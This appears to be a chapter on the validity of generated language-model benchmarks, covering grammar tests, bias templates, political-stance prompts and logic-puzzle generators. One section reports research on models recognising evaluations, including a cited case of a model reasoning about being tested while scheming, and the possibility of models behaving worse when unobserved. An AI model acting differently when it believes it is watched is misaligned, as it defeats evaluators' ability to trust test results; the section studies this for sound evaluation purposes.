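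To validate the test, Warstadt and colleagues took five pairs from each set and had 20 crowd workers choose the acceptable sentence in each. The majority agreed with the answer key on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best of the four models they tested, scored 81.5%. The validation covered 335 of the 67,000 pairs. It checked the answer key, not the naturalness of the sentences, so a worker could pick the right sentence about Sam while finding both versions absurd.

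Warstadt and colleagues argue that the absurdity does no harm because it affects both sentences of a pair equally. The table above supports this, since the implausible message lowers both probabilities in its row, but the grammatical version is still 1,000 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues defend matched pairs on the same grounds. The models that separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly in the pooled data were right about 80% of the time when they compared the two sentences of a pair.

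In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) doubted that the absurdity always cancels out, because an error might matter less in a sentence that is already bizarre. In the table's terms, an error might make a plausible sentence 1,000 times less probable but an implausible one only 10 times less probable, so other small influences could more easily reverse the order. They cited a 2018 study by Sprouse and colleagues, who found that implausibility may affect people's judgements even when they only have to choose between two sentences.

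The derivation by Hu and colleagues can't answer this objection, because it assumes that an error lowers a sentence's probability by about the same amount whatever the message is. They found that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, including in a dataset of implausible sentences. But that would also happen if errors lowered the probability of absurd sentences somewhat less.

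### The same structures with sensible and silly words

A direct test needs sentences that differ only in plausibility. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) introduced such a dataset, SCaMP, which has a plausible and an implausible version with the same sentence structures but different words.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used SCaMP on 25 models. The researchers fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They fitted each probe on plausible sentences and tested it on both the plausible and implausible versions. If the probes had been detecting any kind of oddness instead of ungrammaticality, they should have done badly on the implausible version, where every sentence is odd.

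Averaged over the models, accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, and the largest average drop for any single model was 4.34 points. This is good evidence that implausible content has little effect on how well a probe detects grammatical information. It is indirect evidence about BLiMP, though, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. An average can also obscure constructions where plausibility matters a lot.

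Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also criticized BLiMP's templates for repeating the same few structures, which seems more damaging than the glaciers. The subject and verb are adjacent in four of the six sets that test their agreement, and the subject is always the first noun in the other two. A model could therefore pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, without knowing anything about subjects, and more natural words would not prevent this. They trained very simple models that predict each word or part of speech from the four before it. At least one of these beat BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same speech to children, in about a third of the 67 sets.

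### Generated items against human wording

Two older comparisons kept the task the same but used human wording. CLEVR (2017) is a generated test about pictures of simple coloured shapes, and CLEVR-Humans, from the same year, contains questions that people wrote about such pictures. ParaRules (2020) contains generated logic rules that crowd workers paraphrased. In both cases, models trained on the generated text did much worse on the human text, but improved after further training that included it.

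ParaRules provides better evidence about wording than CLEVR-Humans, because its workers were supposed to keep the meaning of each rule. CLEVR-Humans let its question writers ask about new things, so a wrong answer could be due to unfamiliar phrasing or to a skill the model had never learned. Both results also come from models trained on generated text, for which any human phrasing was new, so they don't carry over easily to models trained on much of the internet.

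A more recent comparison comes from Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, a grammar test for Romanian. Linguists wrote 493 pairs by hand. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 generate 6,000 more for the same 50 grammatical phenomena, and kept the 5,942 on which the people checking them fully agreed. The four existing models they tested all did better on the generated pairs:

| Model | Linguists' pairs (%) | Generated pairs (%) |
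|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2 (Romanian) | 90 | 94 |
| RoBERT (Romanian) | 92 | 95 |
| EuroLLM-9B (multilingual) | 82 | 91 |
| Salamandra-7B (multilingual) | 82 | 90 |

The human check can't explain gaps of 3 to 9 points, because it removed only about 1% of the generated pairs. The gaps may have arisen because Claude wrote simpler sentences, used more common words, or chose phrasing that suited other language models, but the study can't distinguish these explanations.

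Popa and colleagues also trained small models on children's video captions or on a mixture of children's books, subtitles and speech to children. In eight of these ten training set-ups, the models did slightly worse on the generated pairs, so those pairs weren't simply easier. They may have been closer to the web text the larger models were trained on. If so, a wording that is natural for one model can be strange for another.

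All 19 models in the study ranked in almost the same order on both sets, but the scores agreed less closely, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. RoBERT led EuroLLM by 10 points on the linguists' pairs but by only 4 on the generated ones.

Test writers can also start from natural text and generate only the error. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test for Tatar, takes its grammatical sentences from existing text and has people check them. This avoids most of the odd wording that templates produce, but it takes more work per sentence.

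### When natural wording is necessary

The argument for requiring natural wording in a valid test is that people want to know how a system will handle the questions they actually ask. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so an unfamiliar phrase may cause a model to fail even if it has the skill being tested. Repetitive template text may also help a model that lacks the skill. In both cases, the score would be a poor predictor of how the model performs in use.

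The strongest counterexample is research that deliberately uses nonsense words. Suppose a question states that all penguins are birds and all birds have feathers, then asks whether penguins have feathers. A model can answer from general knowledge and ignore both statements. If the question instead states that all wugs are daxes and all daxes have feps, the model can work out whether wugs have feps only by combining the statements.

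Linguists have long separated structure from meaning in this way. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, yet people recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order. Zorro, a grammar test modelled on BLiMP with a simpler vocabulary, also uses deliberately implausible sentences. If the sentences were plausible, a model might score the grammatical one higher because it describes something likely.

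Which side is right depends on the claim. Natural wording is necessary when the claim is about how a system performs in use, or when understanding ordinary language is part of the construct. If a test for a customer-service system contains only tidy template sentences, it leaves out typing errors and vague complaints, and so underrepresents what the system has to do.

Nonsense words are the better choice when the claim is that a model can apply a rule regardless of its subject matter. Items that use them need a comprehension check like the one Wu and colleagues used for base 9, such as a simpler question about whether the text states that all wugs are daxes.

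Success on nonsense items is strong evidence that a model can use the structure, because it has little else to rely on, but failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the oddness of the items could be the cause. With natural content, failure is the stronger evidence, because general knowledge can produce a correct answer but rarely explains a wrong one.

The most informative design therefore uses both. Suppose a model gets 95% of the penguin questions right and 60% of the wug questions. If it gets 98% of the simpler wug questions right, it probably relied on general knowledge about penguins to answer the first set. If it gets only 62% of them right, the invented words are more likely the problem.

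### Questions that people need answered

Some evaluators want realistic tasks as well as natural wording. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports the view of Ofir Press, a co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that a benchmark should consist of tasks people really do. His criterion is whether a system that solved the benchmark would make someone more productive. SWE-bench meets it because its tasks are real problems reported in software projects. Sorting sentences into 19 sentiment categories does not, and neither does a medical question in which the patient describes a sore elbow and asks the doctor to choose option C.

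This demand is sensible when someone claims that a system will be useful at work. A developer who wants help fixing bugs learns more from tests on real bugs than from puzzles, however well worded. The elbow example also shows a fault that a check of grammar and plausibility could miss, since a sore elbow is believable and only the multiple-choice format is out of place.

A test item does not have to be a useful task to be valid. Nobody needs the letters on an optician's chart read aloud, but reading them is a good test of eyesight because opticians know how the result relates to seeing other things. An arithmetic question about pencils could be justified in the same way if scores on it predicted how well models do the arithmetic that people need done. Without such evidence, a real, useful task has a considerable advantage, because the evaluator's claim requires a smaller inference from the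 test result.

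## Template wording in tests of social bias and values

The pencil question has the answer 39 however it is worded, so an evaluator can see when a clumsy phrase stops models from reaching it. Some generated tests measure a disposition, a tendency to respond in one way rather than another, such as linking mathematics with men or writing favourably about a political issue. Most of these tests have no correct answers. If a model links mathematics with men in one sentence and with women in another, the evaluator has no answer key to determine which response shows the model's real tendency, or whether it has a single tendency at all. The test therefore measures the effect of the template's wording along with any disposition the model has.

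### How a template produces a bias score

A typical bias template has a slot for a social group, [T], and another for an attribute, [A], as in "[T] likes [A]". With "math" as the attribute, it produces the pair "man likes math" and "woman likes math". If the language model assigns a higher probability to "man likes math", the evaluator counts that as a stereotyped choice. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped choices over many pairs.

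An equal number of pairs use attributes from the arts, where preferring the woman is the stereotyped choice. A model that always assigned "man" the higher probability would make the stereotyped choice in every mathematics pair and no arts pair, so it would score 50%, the same as a model with no preference.

Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *BiasTestGPT*, compared templates of this kind with sentences that ChatGPT wrote around the same words. These are some of their results for GPT-2 medium, a version of the early OpenAI model:

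| Sentence | Origin | More probable word |
|---|---|---|
| [T] likes math | Template | woman |
| [T] like math | Template | man |
| [T] is interested in math | Template | woman |
| The [T] was very good at math. | ChatGPT | man |
| The [T] is good at math. | ChatGPT | man |
| The [T] performed very well in math. | ChatGPT | woman |
| The [T] has a degree in math. | ChatGPT | man |

The model made the stereotyped choice in one of the three templates and in three of the four generated sentences. Kocielnik and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate disagreement, so the typical gap is smaller. All three templates are missing an article before "man" or "woman", and the one that drew a stereotyped choice also has the wrong verb form.

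The average scores from the two methods correlated at 0.39 across 15 kinds of bias and at 0.45 across ten models. With so few data points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. An evaluator could easily identify a different model as the most biased depending on the method.

The generated sentences gave scores that were 3.1% higher on average, and Kocielnik and colleagues concluded that these sentences were better at detecting bias. That doesn't follow, because the true amount of bias is unknown and the higher scores may be further from it. The researchers inspected about 1,500 of the generated sentences and found faults in 19.1%. One faulty sentence was "The girl is very bad at geometry." A model that prefers this to the same sentence about a boy agrees with the stereotype, but the scoring rule counts the choice as going against it, because the rule is based only on the pairing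 of "girl" with "geometry".

### Small edits to existing templates

ChatGPT's sentences differ from the templates in length, grammar and content all at once, which makes it hard to tell what moved the scores. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, had already run a more controlled test. They took templates from published bias tests and changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, altered punctuation, swapped in synonyms or added words that left the main content alone. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which edits to keep. The researchers then measured bias in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on four tasks:

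| Task | Templates (edited versions) | Measure of bias | Originals | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive | 7 (40) | Which gender's sentences the model rates as more positive | Men's for 6 templates, no clear difference for 1 | 13 of the 40 gave a different result |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1 (3) | Share of "neutral" verdicts, women minus men | −11.4 points | +2.8 points on average |
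| Detecting toxic text | 5 (43) | Uneven false alarms across groups; uneven misses | 7.69; 1.22 | 5.78; 2.77 |
| Filling in a missing word | 1 (4) | Share of positive traits linked more with men | 21.7% | 52.5% on average |

The second task does have a correct answer. The statement that a doctor bought a coat neither implies nor rules out that a woman bought one, so the right verdict is "neutral". Bias appears as a difference between the genders in how often the model gets this right. With the original template, the model answered "neutral" 11.4 points less often for women than for men. When the researchers put the template into the passive voice ("A coat was bought by a doctor"), it answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for women. The small average in the table includes swings in both directions.

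In the missing-word task, the original template was "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]." Changing "is" to "was" raised the share of positive traits linked more with men from 21.7% to 66.5%, while changing it to "can be described as" cut the share to 6.1%. The share for negative traits moved in the same directions, to 71.0% with "was" and 2.7% with "can be described as". The edits therefore mostly shifted the model towards one gender for positive and negative traits alike, although the scoring method includes a correction meant to remove such a general preference.

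One response is that these edits did change the meaning a little, as Seshadri and colleagues partly concede. A sentence in the past tense may resemble biographies and history books, which are more often about men. In that case the model's associations depend on context, and each template's score fairly describes the model's behavior on that template but not the model in general.

Published tests made this mistake easy to make. The test for the second task has about 2 million instances, all from a single template. With that many instances, chance variation between them has a negligible effect on the result, but the test can't show how a different wording would change it.

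### Rewording a test in 2026

RoBERTa is small and old, so newer models might be steadier. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from November 2026 about decision models, which assign a probability to each of a list of possible answers instead of writing text. One test gives a model the location of an inhabited place and asks it to rate the average intelligence, morality or attractiveness of the residents from 0.0 to 9.9. The researchers define an unbiased model as one that gives constant or random ratings. They used infant mortality as a proxy for socioeconomic conditions, and all six models they tested gave lower ratings to places with worse conditions.

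They were concerned that a developer might have trained a model to look unbiased on the published wording. To check, they reworded the test in four ways for two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14, using 500 locations. These are the results for intelligence when the models saw only coordinates. A correlation of −1 would mean that the ratings fell steadily as infant mortality rose:

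| Wording | GPT-6 Luna, correlation | GPT-6 Luna, refusals | Jev-1.14, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | 10% | −0.75 |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | 4% | −0.75 |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | 0% | −0.73 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 17% | −0.72 |
| Reversed scale (0.0 is highest) | −0.49 | 61% | −0.76 |

Jev-1.14 never refused, and its correlation barely changed, staying between −0.83 and −0.90 when place names replaced coordinates. GPT-6 Luna's correlation was negative in every version except the reversed scale with place names, where it was near zero (−0.01). Neither model looked less biased on the original wording than on the others, so there was no sign that training had targeted that wording.

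GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate was much less stable. It fell to zero with the wording "How smart the people who live here are" and rose to 61% when the scale was reversed. The correlation under the reversed scale covers only the 39% of places that the model rated, which may differ from those it refused to rate.

Refusals also affect the main bias score of the study:

B = ρ × MAD × α²

Here ρ is the correlation, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and α is the share of questions answered. Based on the rounded figures, reversing the scale shrinks GPT-6 Luna's score from about −0.039 to −0.010, mostly because α² falls from 0.81 to 0.15. The model would appear to have lost three-quarters of its bias, even though it ranked the places it did rate about as unfairly as before.

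Jev-1.14 has a similar problem without any refusals. With place names, reversing the scale moved its ratings closer together, so B went from about −0.63 to −0.29, although ρ hardly changed. The ranking of places is therefore stable, but the size of the bias depends on the scale, so an evaluator who reports that size has to say which scale produced it.

Two factual topics, temperature and infant mortality, served as controls. Both models' ratings tracked the facts under every wording, except that Jev-1.14 spread its probability almost evenly over the possible infant mortality ratings when the scale was reversed, instead of reversing its ratings to match. The reversed scale evidently adds an auxiliary demand, so a changed result under it is weaker evidence that a model's disposition has changed.

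### Templates from real requests

Since no single wording is the correct one, evaluators need a reason for the wordings they choose. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses wordings taken from people's requests to chatbots for help with writing. It was designed to measure whether models lean towards one side of a political issue when a user hasn't asked them to.

The researchers began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations. They filtered these, partly with classifiers that they checked against human labels, down to 8,700 requests for help writing about political matters. Four graduate students then replaced the issue in each request with a slot. They also removed words that favoured a side but kept the original spelling and punctuation. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

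This produced 3,916 templates. The researchers combined each of them with 212 issues, also drawn from the messages, in neutral, positive and negative versions ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which makes 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, or marked it as a refusal. On 500 responses that people had labelled, it often confused entirely favourable responses with mostly favourable ones, but almost never confused favourable with unfavourable.

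Röttger and colleagues treat the variation between wordings as part of the result. They report a stance only if at least half of a model's responses to an issue share it. In November 2024, GPT-4o-mini had such a stance on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, and each of the other seven models had one on at least 156. Many of these tendencies thus persisted across a thousand different requests. A test with one template could not have distinguished these issues from those where no stance reached half of the responses.

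The method fixes two weaknesses of the older tests by taking its wording from the situation that the claim is about and by having the model write a text as it would for a user. Röttger and others had earlier found that the opinions models pick in multiple-choice questions often differ from those they express in open-ended writing.

The prompts are still partly artificial. Combining every template with every issue produces requests that few people would make, such as a chaotic rap about the Yugoslav Wars. The researchers also removed duplicate templates, so a common request counts as much as one that a single user typed once. The results therefore measure how widely a stance holds across wordings, which may not match how often users would encounter it.

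### Items that models recognise as tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that a question comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can recognize tests. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions that worked best on a sample of the transcripts. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

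Models gave a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random ordinary one with a probability between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Guessing would give 0.5. Newer models from the same company did better. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues reported up to 0.83 for nine models, but it used other transcripts and questions, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress over time.

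These figures probably overstate how recognisable test questions are in themselves. Coding sessions and similar tasks made up 44% of the ordinary transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations, so the type of task was a clue. The transcripts also contained a model's replies, and every judge found those by Claude models more typical of ordinary use. The researchers also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise.

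There is some evidence that models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. They also cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed models' behaviour on safety-related tasks. This is good evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is on an ordinary bias template or moral dilemma.

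The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A model might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it has concluded that nobody will be harmed. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a score on artificial dilemmas is a best or worst case.

Results from artificial dilemmas are also sensitive to wording. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which asks models to choose whether or not to report a wrongdoer, cites Oh and Demberg's 2025 finding that changing the prompt can alter the results for such scenarios. It also cites surveys in which small changes to a scenario shifted people's average preferences, so a model whose answers change with the details isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

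Rewording a dilemma can show whether a result depends on one phrase, but if every version looks like a test, it can't rule out that the model answers differently because it recognizes one. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of intelligence stayed close to 5.0 in all the versions that used the 0.0 to 9.9 scale. This could be how the model treats places generally, or how it responds to any question that asks it to rate people's intelligence. An evaluator could test this by putting the same places into a request a user might plausibly make, such as choosing between two towns for a new office that needs skilled staff, and checking whether the poorer town still does as well as the richer one.

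## Which problems a generator samples

The wording of a question affects how a model answers it, but a generator also controls which questions come up and how often. An author may think carefully about which questions are possible but little about how likely each one is, so the probabilities end up depending on details of the code.

The pencil template, for example, allows 879 combinations of numbers. One program might draw the number of boxes, the box size and the gift at random, and start again whenever the gift is too large. Every valid combination is then equally likely, so questions about 2 boxes of 6 pencils make up 1.3% of the test (11 of the 879 combinations). Another program might draw the number of boxes and the box size first, and then choose a gift that fits. Each pairing of boxes and size is then equally likely, so questions about 2 boxes of 6 make up 3.1% (1 of the 32 pairings).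 The two programs can produce the same questions, but the second produces the smallest total two and a half times as often.

### A small logic generator

That difference hardly matters for pencils, but in logic puzzles the sampling can determine whether a test requires any reasoning. Suppose a program picks ten adjectives and lists five of them as true of Alice. It then adds random rules that each link two of the ten, such as "If Alice is kind, she is tall". The question is whether one of the other five adjectives follows.

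If no rule leads to that adjective, the answer is plainly false. If a rule leads to it directly from a stated fact, the answer is true after one step. Only the remaining questions require the solver to look further back:

| Number of rules | False, because no rule leads there | True in one step | Needs a longer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 12 | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| 40 | 1% | 90% | 9% |

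Changing the number of rules doesn't help much, because the last column can reach at most 22%. With 40 rules, a model that always answered "true" would score at least 90%.

### Where the hard problems are

Computer scientists had the same trouble with satisfiability (SAT) problems. Solving one means deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can take values that meet every condition on a list. In 3-SAT, each condition (a clause) involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and is met if at least one of the three parts holds. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, so random ones look like a good source of hard questions.

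Most of them are easy, however. A random setting of the variables meets any one clause with probability 7/8. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so a problem with c clauses per variable has on average this many solutions:

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(cn)

With 50 variables and 2 clauses per variable, a problem has nearly 1.8 billion solutions on average, and a search soon finds one. With 6 clauses per variable, the average is 0.0045, so at most about one problem in 220 has any solution. A search usually meets contradictions early and can then stop.

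Difficult problems are concentrated between these extremes. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) reported this pattern in several kinds of problem, including SAT and graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. Near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems, many settings almost work, and a search follows each one a long way before failing. Earlier researchers had reported that graph colouring was almost always easy, which Cheeseman and colleagues attributed to samples in which trivial problems far outnumbered hard ones.

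*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that a generator with the right settings could reliably produce hard problems. For 3-SAT, difficulty peaks near 4.26 clauses per variable, where about half of the problems have a solution. The ratio at which half are solvable depends slightly on the number of variables, and *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) puts it at about 4.24 for 2,000 variables. If a generator draws the ratio evenly from 1 to 10, only one problem in nine will fall between 4 and 5.

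Careless sampling had already misled researchers. Cook and Mitchell describe a 1979 analysis in which a standard search method solved random SAT problems quickly on average. Four years later, Franco and Paull showed that the speed came from the choice of problems. Guessing settings at random would almost always solve a large problem of that kind after a fixed number of tries. Cook and Mitchell also report that most published experiments on a related family of formulas had used ratios in the easy region. Some of those formulas had thousands of variables, yet a search could solve them after backing up only two or three times.

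Researchers who know about the peak can still use a flawed generator. In the related field of constraint satisfaction, where variables can take more than two values, researchers relied for years on four standard random generators. *Problems with Random Problems*, a set of lecture slides, counts more than 40 papers that used them. In 1997, Achlioptas and colleagues proved that almost all the problems from these generators become trivial as problem size increases. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001), in *Random constraint satisfaction*, trace this partly to variables for which every value is ruled out, so that the problem has no solution. According to the slides, few experiments at typical sizes were affected. *Flawed and Flawless Problems*, a companion slide, reports that an undergraduate later found that two supposedly equivalent definitions of the repaired generator differed.

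The peak also describes only typical problems. In *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, Gent and Walsh (1994) found a region away from the peak where difficulty varies enormously between problems. Cook and Mitchell note that improved search methods seem able to handle the unusually hard ones, so their difficulty depends on the method. A problem that is hard for a search program may not be hard for a language model, so an evaluator has to check difficulty for the model separately.

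### Hard rules in English

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) applied these findings to language models. They started with RuleTaker, a generated test from 2020 with facts and rules such as "All rough people are green". RuleTaker's rule language can express problems as hard as 3-SAT, but its generator doesn't necessarily produce them.

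RuleTaker's questions were translated into SAT problems and given to Z3, a standard solver, to count how often it had to choose a value for a variable and how often it hit a contradiction and had to back up. The median was zero for both counts, so at least half of the questions required neither.

Richardson and Sabharwal then generated random 3-SAT problems near the halfway point, where the chance of a solution is between 40% and 60%, and turned the clauses into English rules. One of their rules reads "If carrot and not steak then apples". They used a modified version of this method to build harder puzzles in RuleTaker's own style. Models that they had trained on ordinary RuleTaker questions did badly on these:

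| Model | Ordinary RuleTaker (%) | Harder version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 97.5 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa | 98.7 | 59.6 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 43.0 | 50.0 |

The harder puzzles had only five to seven variables, so their size probably doesn't explain the difficulty. The models could also learn this kind of reasoning. After training on more than 100,000 problems from near the halfway point, T5 averaged 93.4% on new problems of the same kind with 5 to 12 variables. The ordinary RuleTaker score had mostly measured how well the models handled easy questions.

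The choice of problems also affected what the models learned. Richardson and Sabharwal trained three copies of T5 on problems with ten variables, changing only how they chose the problems. The copy trained on randomly chosen problems got 78.7% of hard test problems right, while the copy trained on problems near the halfway point got 86.4%. The halfway-point copy also did better on easy problems (92.4% against 89.7%). Training on the easiest problems gave about the same results as random choice, which suggests that random choice mainly supplied easy problems.

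Even the best-trained model had not learned a general method. It scored 51.8% on hard problems with 50 variables, which is little better than guessing.

### One space of puzzles and two ways to sample it

RuleTaker's generator left out most of the hard cases. But a model can also fail when its training puzzles come from a generator that can produce every puzzle in the test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a class of puzzles they called SimpleLogic.

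Each SimpleLogic puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, states some of them as facts about a person named Alice, and includes at most four rules per adjective. A rule has one to three conditions, as in "If smart and cautious, sad." The model must say whether a given adjective follows from the facts and rules. A puzzle's depth is the number of reasoning steps it needs, which ranges from zero to six.

They tested BERT, a language model from 2018. Before training it, they worked out by hand parameters that make BERT carry out one step of deduction in each layer after the first. This version solved every puzzle up to a depth of 10, so BERT is large enough for the task. It was still unclear whether training on examples would lead it to a correct method.

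The researchers wrote two generators. The rule-first generator randomly picks how many adjectives, facts and rules to include, fills them in at random and then computes the answer. The answer-first generator first chooses at random which adjectives will be true, then writes facts and rules that agree with that choice. Both generators can produce any puzzle in the space, but with different probabilities.

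Zhang and colleagues sampled 560,000 puzzles from each, with 80,000 at every depth, and trained a separate copy of BERT on each collection. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new puzzles:

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
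| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic are the same for both generators, so a copy that had learned them would have passed both tests. Testing the copies only on familiar puzzles would have hidden this failure. Training on a mixture of the two collections didn't solve the problem. The resulting model got at least 95% right at every depth on new puzzles from the mixture, but when the researchers altered the answer-first generator slightly, so that true answers had more alternative proofs, the model's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

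Part of the explanation is that the number of rules helps predict the answer. Among rule-first puzzles, 49.9% of those with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Adding a rule can create a proof but never destroys one, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true answers. Answer-first puzzles show the same tendency, but its strength at each number of rules differs, so a model that has learned the pattern in one kind of puzzle will misjudge the other.

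To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-first collection. For every number of rules up to 80, about half of the puzzles were true. These are the results at depth 6:

| Training puzzles | Rule-first (%) | Balanced rule-first (%) | Answer-first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

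The copy trained on ordinary puzzles lost 7.2 points on the balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the number of rules can explain the loss. This is slightly too strong. The copy trained on balanced puzzles also did 2.6 points worse on balanced puzzles than on ordinary ones, so the balanced puzzles are probably a little harder. Reliance on the number of rules is still the best explanation for the rest of the loss.

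Balancing the number of rules improved accuracy on answer-first puzzles by 10.8 points but left it far below 97%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to other cues, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule. This is plausible because these cues do predict the answers, but the researchers didn't remove the cues and retrain the model.

Removing several cues at once soon requires generating far more puzzles than are kept. Among rule-first puzzles with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% are true. Balancing these means keeping only as many true puzzles as false ones, so the generator has to produce about 5.5 times as many puzzles as the final collection needs. When the researchers also fixed the number of rules at 58 and kept the average number of conditions within a narrow range, 99.1% of the puzzles were true, and the generator had to produce 55.6 times as many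 as needed.

The experiment shows what can go wrong when a developer trains a model on a generator's output and then tests it on more of the same. This is now a practical concern because libraries such as REASONING GYM supply generated problems for training. A test from a second generator that samples the same problems with different probabilities would reveal a failure that new puzzles from the first generator would miss. The experiment doesn't estimate how well current models reason, because BERT is tiny by 2026 standards and the researchers trained it specifically on these puzzles.

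Recent generators control some features of their problems. *ArgGYM* discards candidates that lack the intended kind of reasoning, and the difficulty setting in *Reasoning Core* can change the depth of a proof. The rest of the code still determines how likely each remaining problem is. In the SimpleLogic experiment, the same model scored 95.5% on problems from one generator and 57.3% on problems of the same depth from another, so stating the depth of a test's problems isn't enough to describe them.

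### Shortcuts and prompt-only baselines

The number of rules in SimpleLogic is an example of a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. To look for shortcuts, evaluators use a prompt-only baseline, a deliberately limited method that tries to predict the answer from information such as the most common answer, the length of the question or only part of the text. If the baseline does well, a high score on the test is weak evidence of the skill.

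Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, used such baselines on bAbI, a 2015 set of 20 template-generated tasks in which a model reads a short passage and answers a question about it. They trained the same kind of neural network three times on each task, once on the full data, once on passages with randomly assigned questions, and once on questions with randomised passages.

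Networks that couldn't see the right question got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. These are some of the individual results:

| bAbI task | Full data (%) | Passage only (%) | Question only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 53 | 18 |
| 3 | 39 | 60 | 22 |
| 13 | 94 | 94 | 18 |
| 18 | 93 | 53 | 91 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Tasks 13 and 20 didn't require the question, and task 18 hardly required the passage. On task 3, the network scored 60% without the right question and only 39% on the full data. The 39% mainly shows that this network was bad at the task, but the 60% still shows that the passages contain a useful cue. An evaluator should also compare each baseline with guessing, since 50% is unremarkable on a yes-or-no task but high on a task with ten possible answers.

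Kaushik and Lipton suspect that people overlook such faults in generated tests because nobody needs to spend much time reading the items. They recommend that anyone who publishes a reading test also publish these baselines. Despite these faults, bAbI scores may still agree with scores on human-written tests, since systems that can use shortcuts may also read well.

A successful baseline shows that a shortcut exists but not that a particular model uses it. A model that has never seen the generator's output has had little chance to learn that the answer to a puzzle with 80 rules is usually "true". It can still benefit by accident, for example if it tends to answer "true" when a puzzle is too long for it to follow. Balancing the answers removes that advantage.

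A failed baseline is evidence against only the cues it could detect. Someone who checked the most common answer in SimpleLogic but not the number of rules could easily conclude that the puzzles had no shortcuts. Training a reasonably strong model on part of the input, as Kaushik and Lipton did, can reveal cues that nobody thought to list.

### Few words and few sentence frames

A generator may also sample a very narrow range of language. Kaushik and Lipton point out that bAbI uses about 150 different words, while a reading test built from CNN news articles uses close to 120,000. SimpleLogic has 150 adjectives and one person, Alice. Richardson and Sabharwal use about 50 nouns for food in one set of puzzles and about 50 for people and their occupations in another.

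A large number of instances can hide how little their wording varies. There are more than 591 million ways to choose five adjectives from a list of 150, but SimpleLogic puts all of them into the same sentence, "Alice is X," so a model that has learned to handle that sentence can handle every fact in the test.

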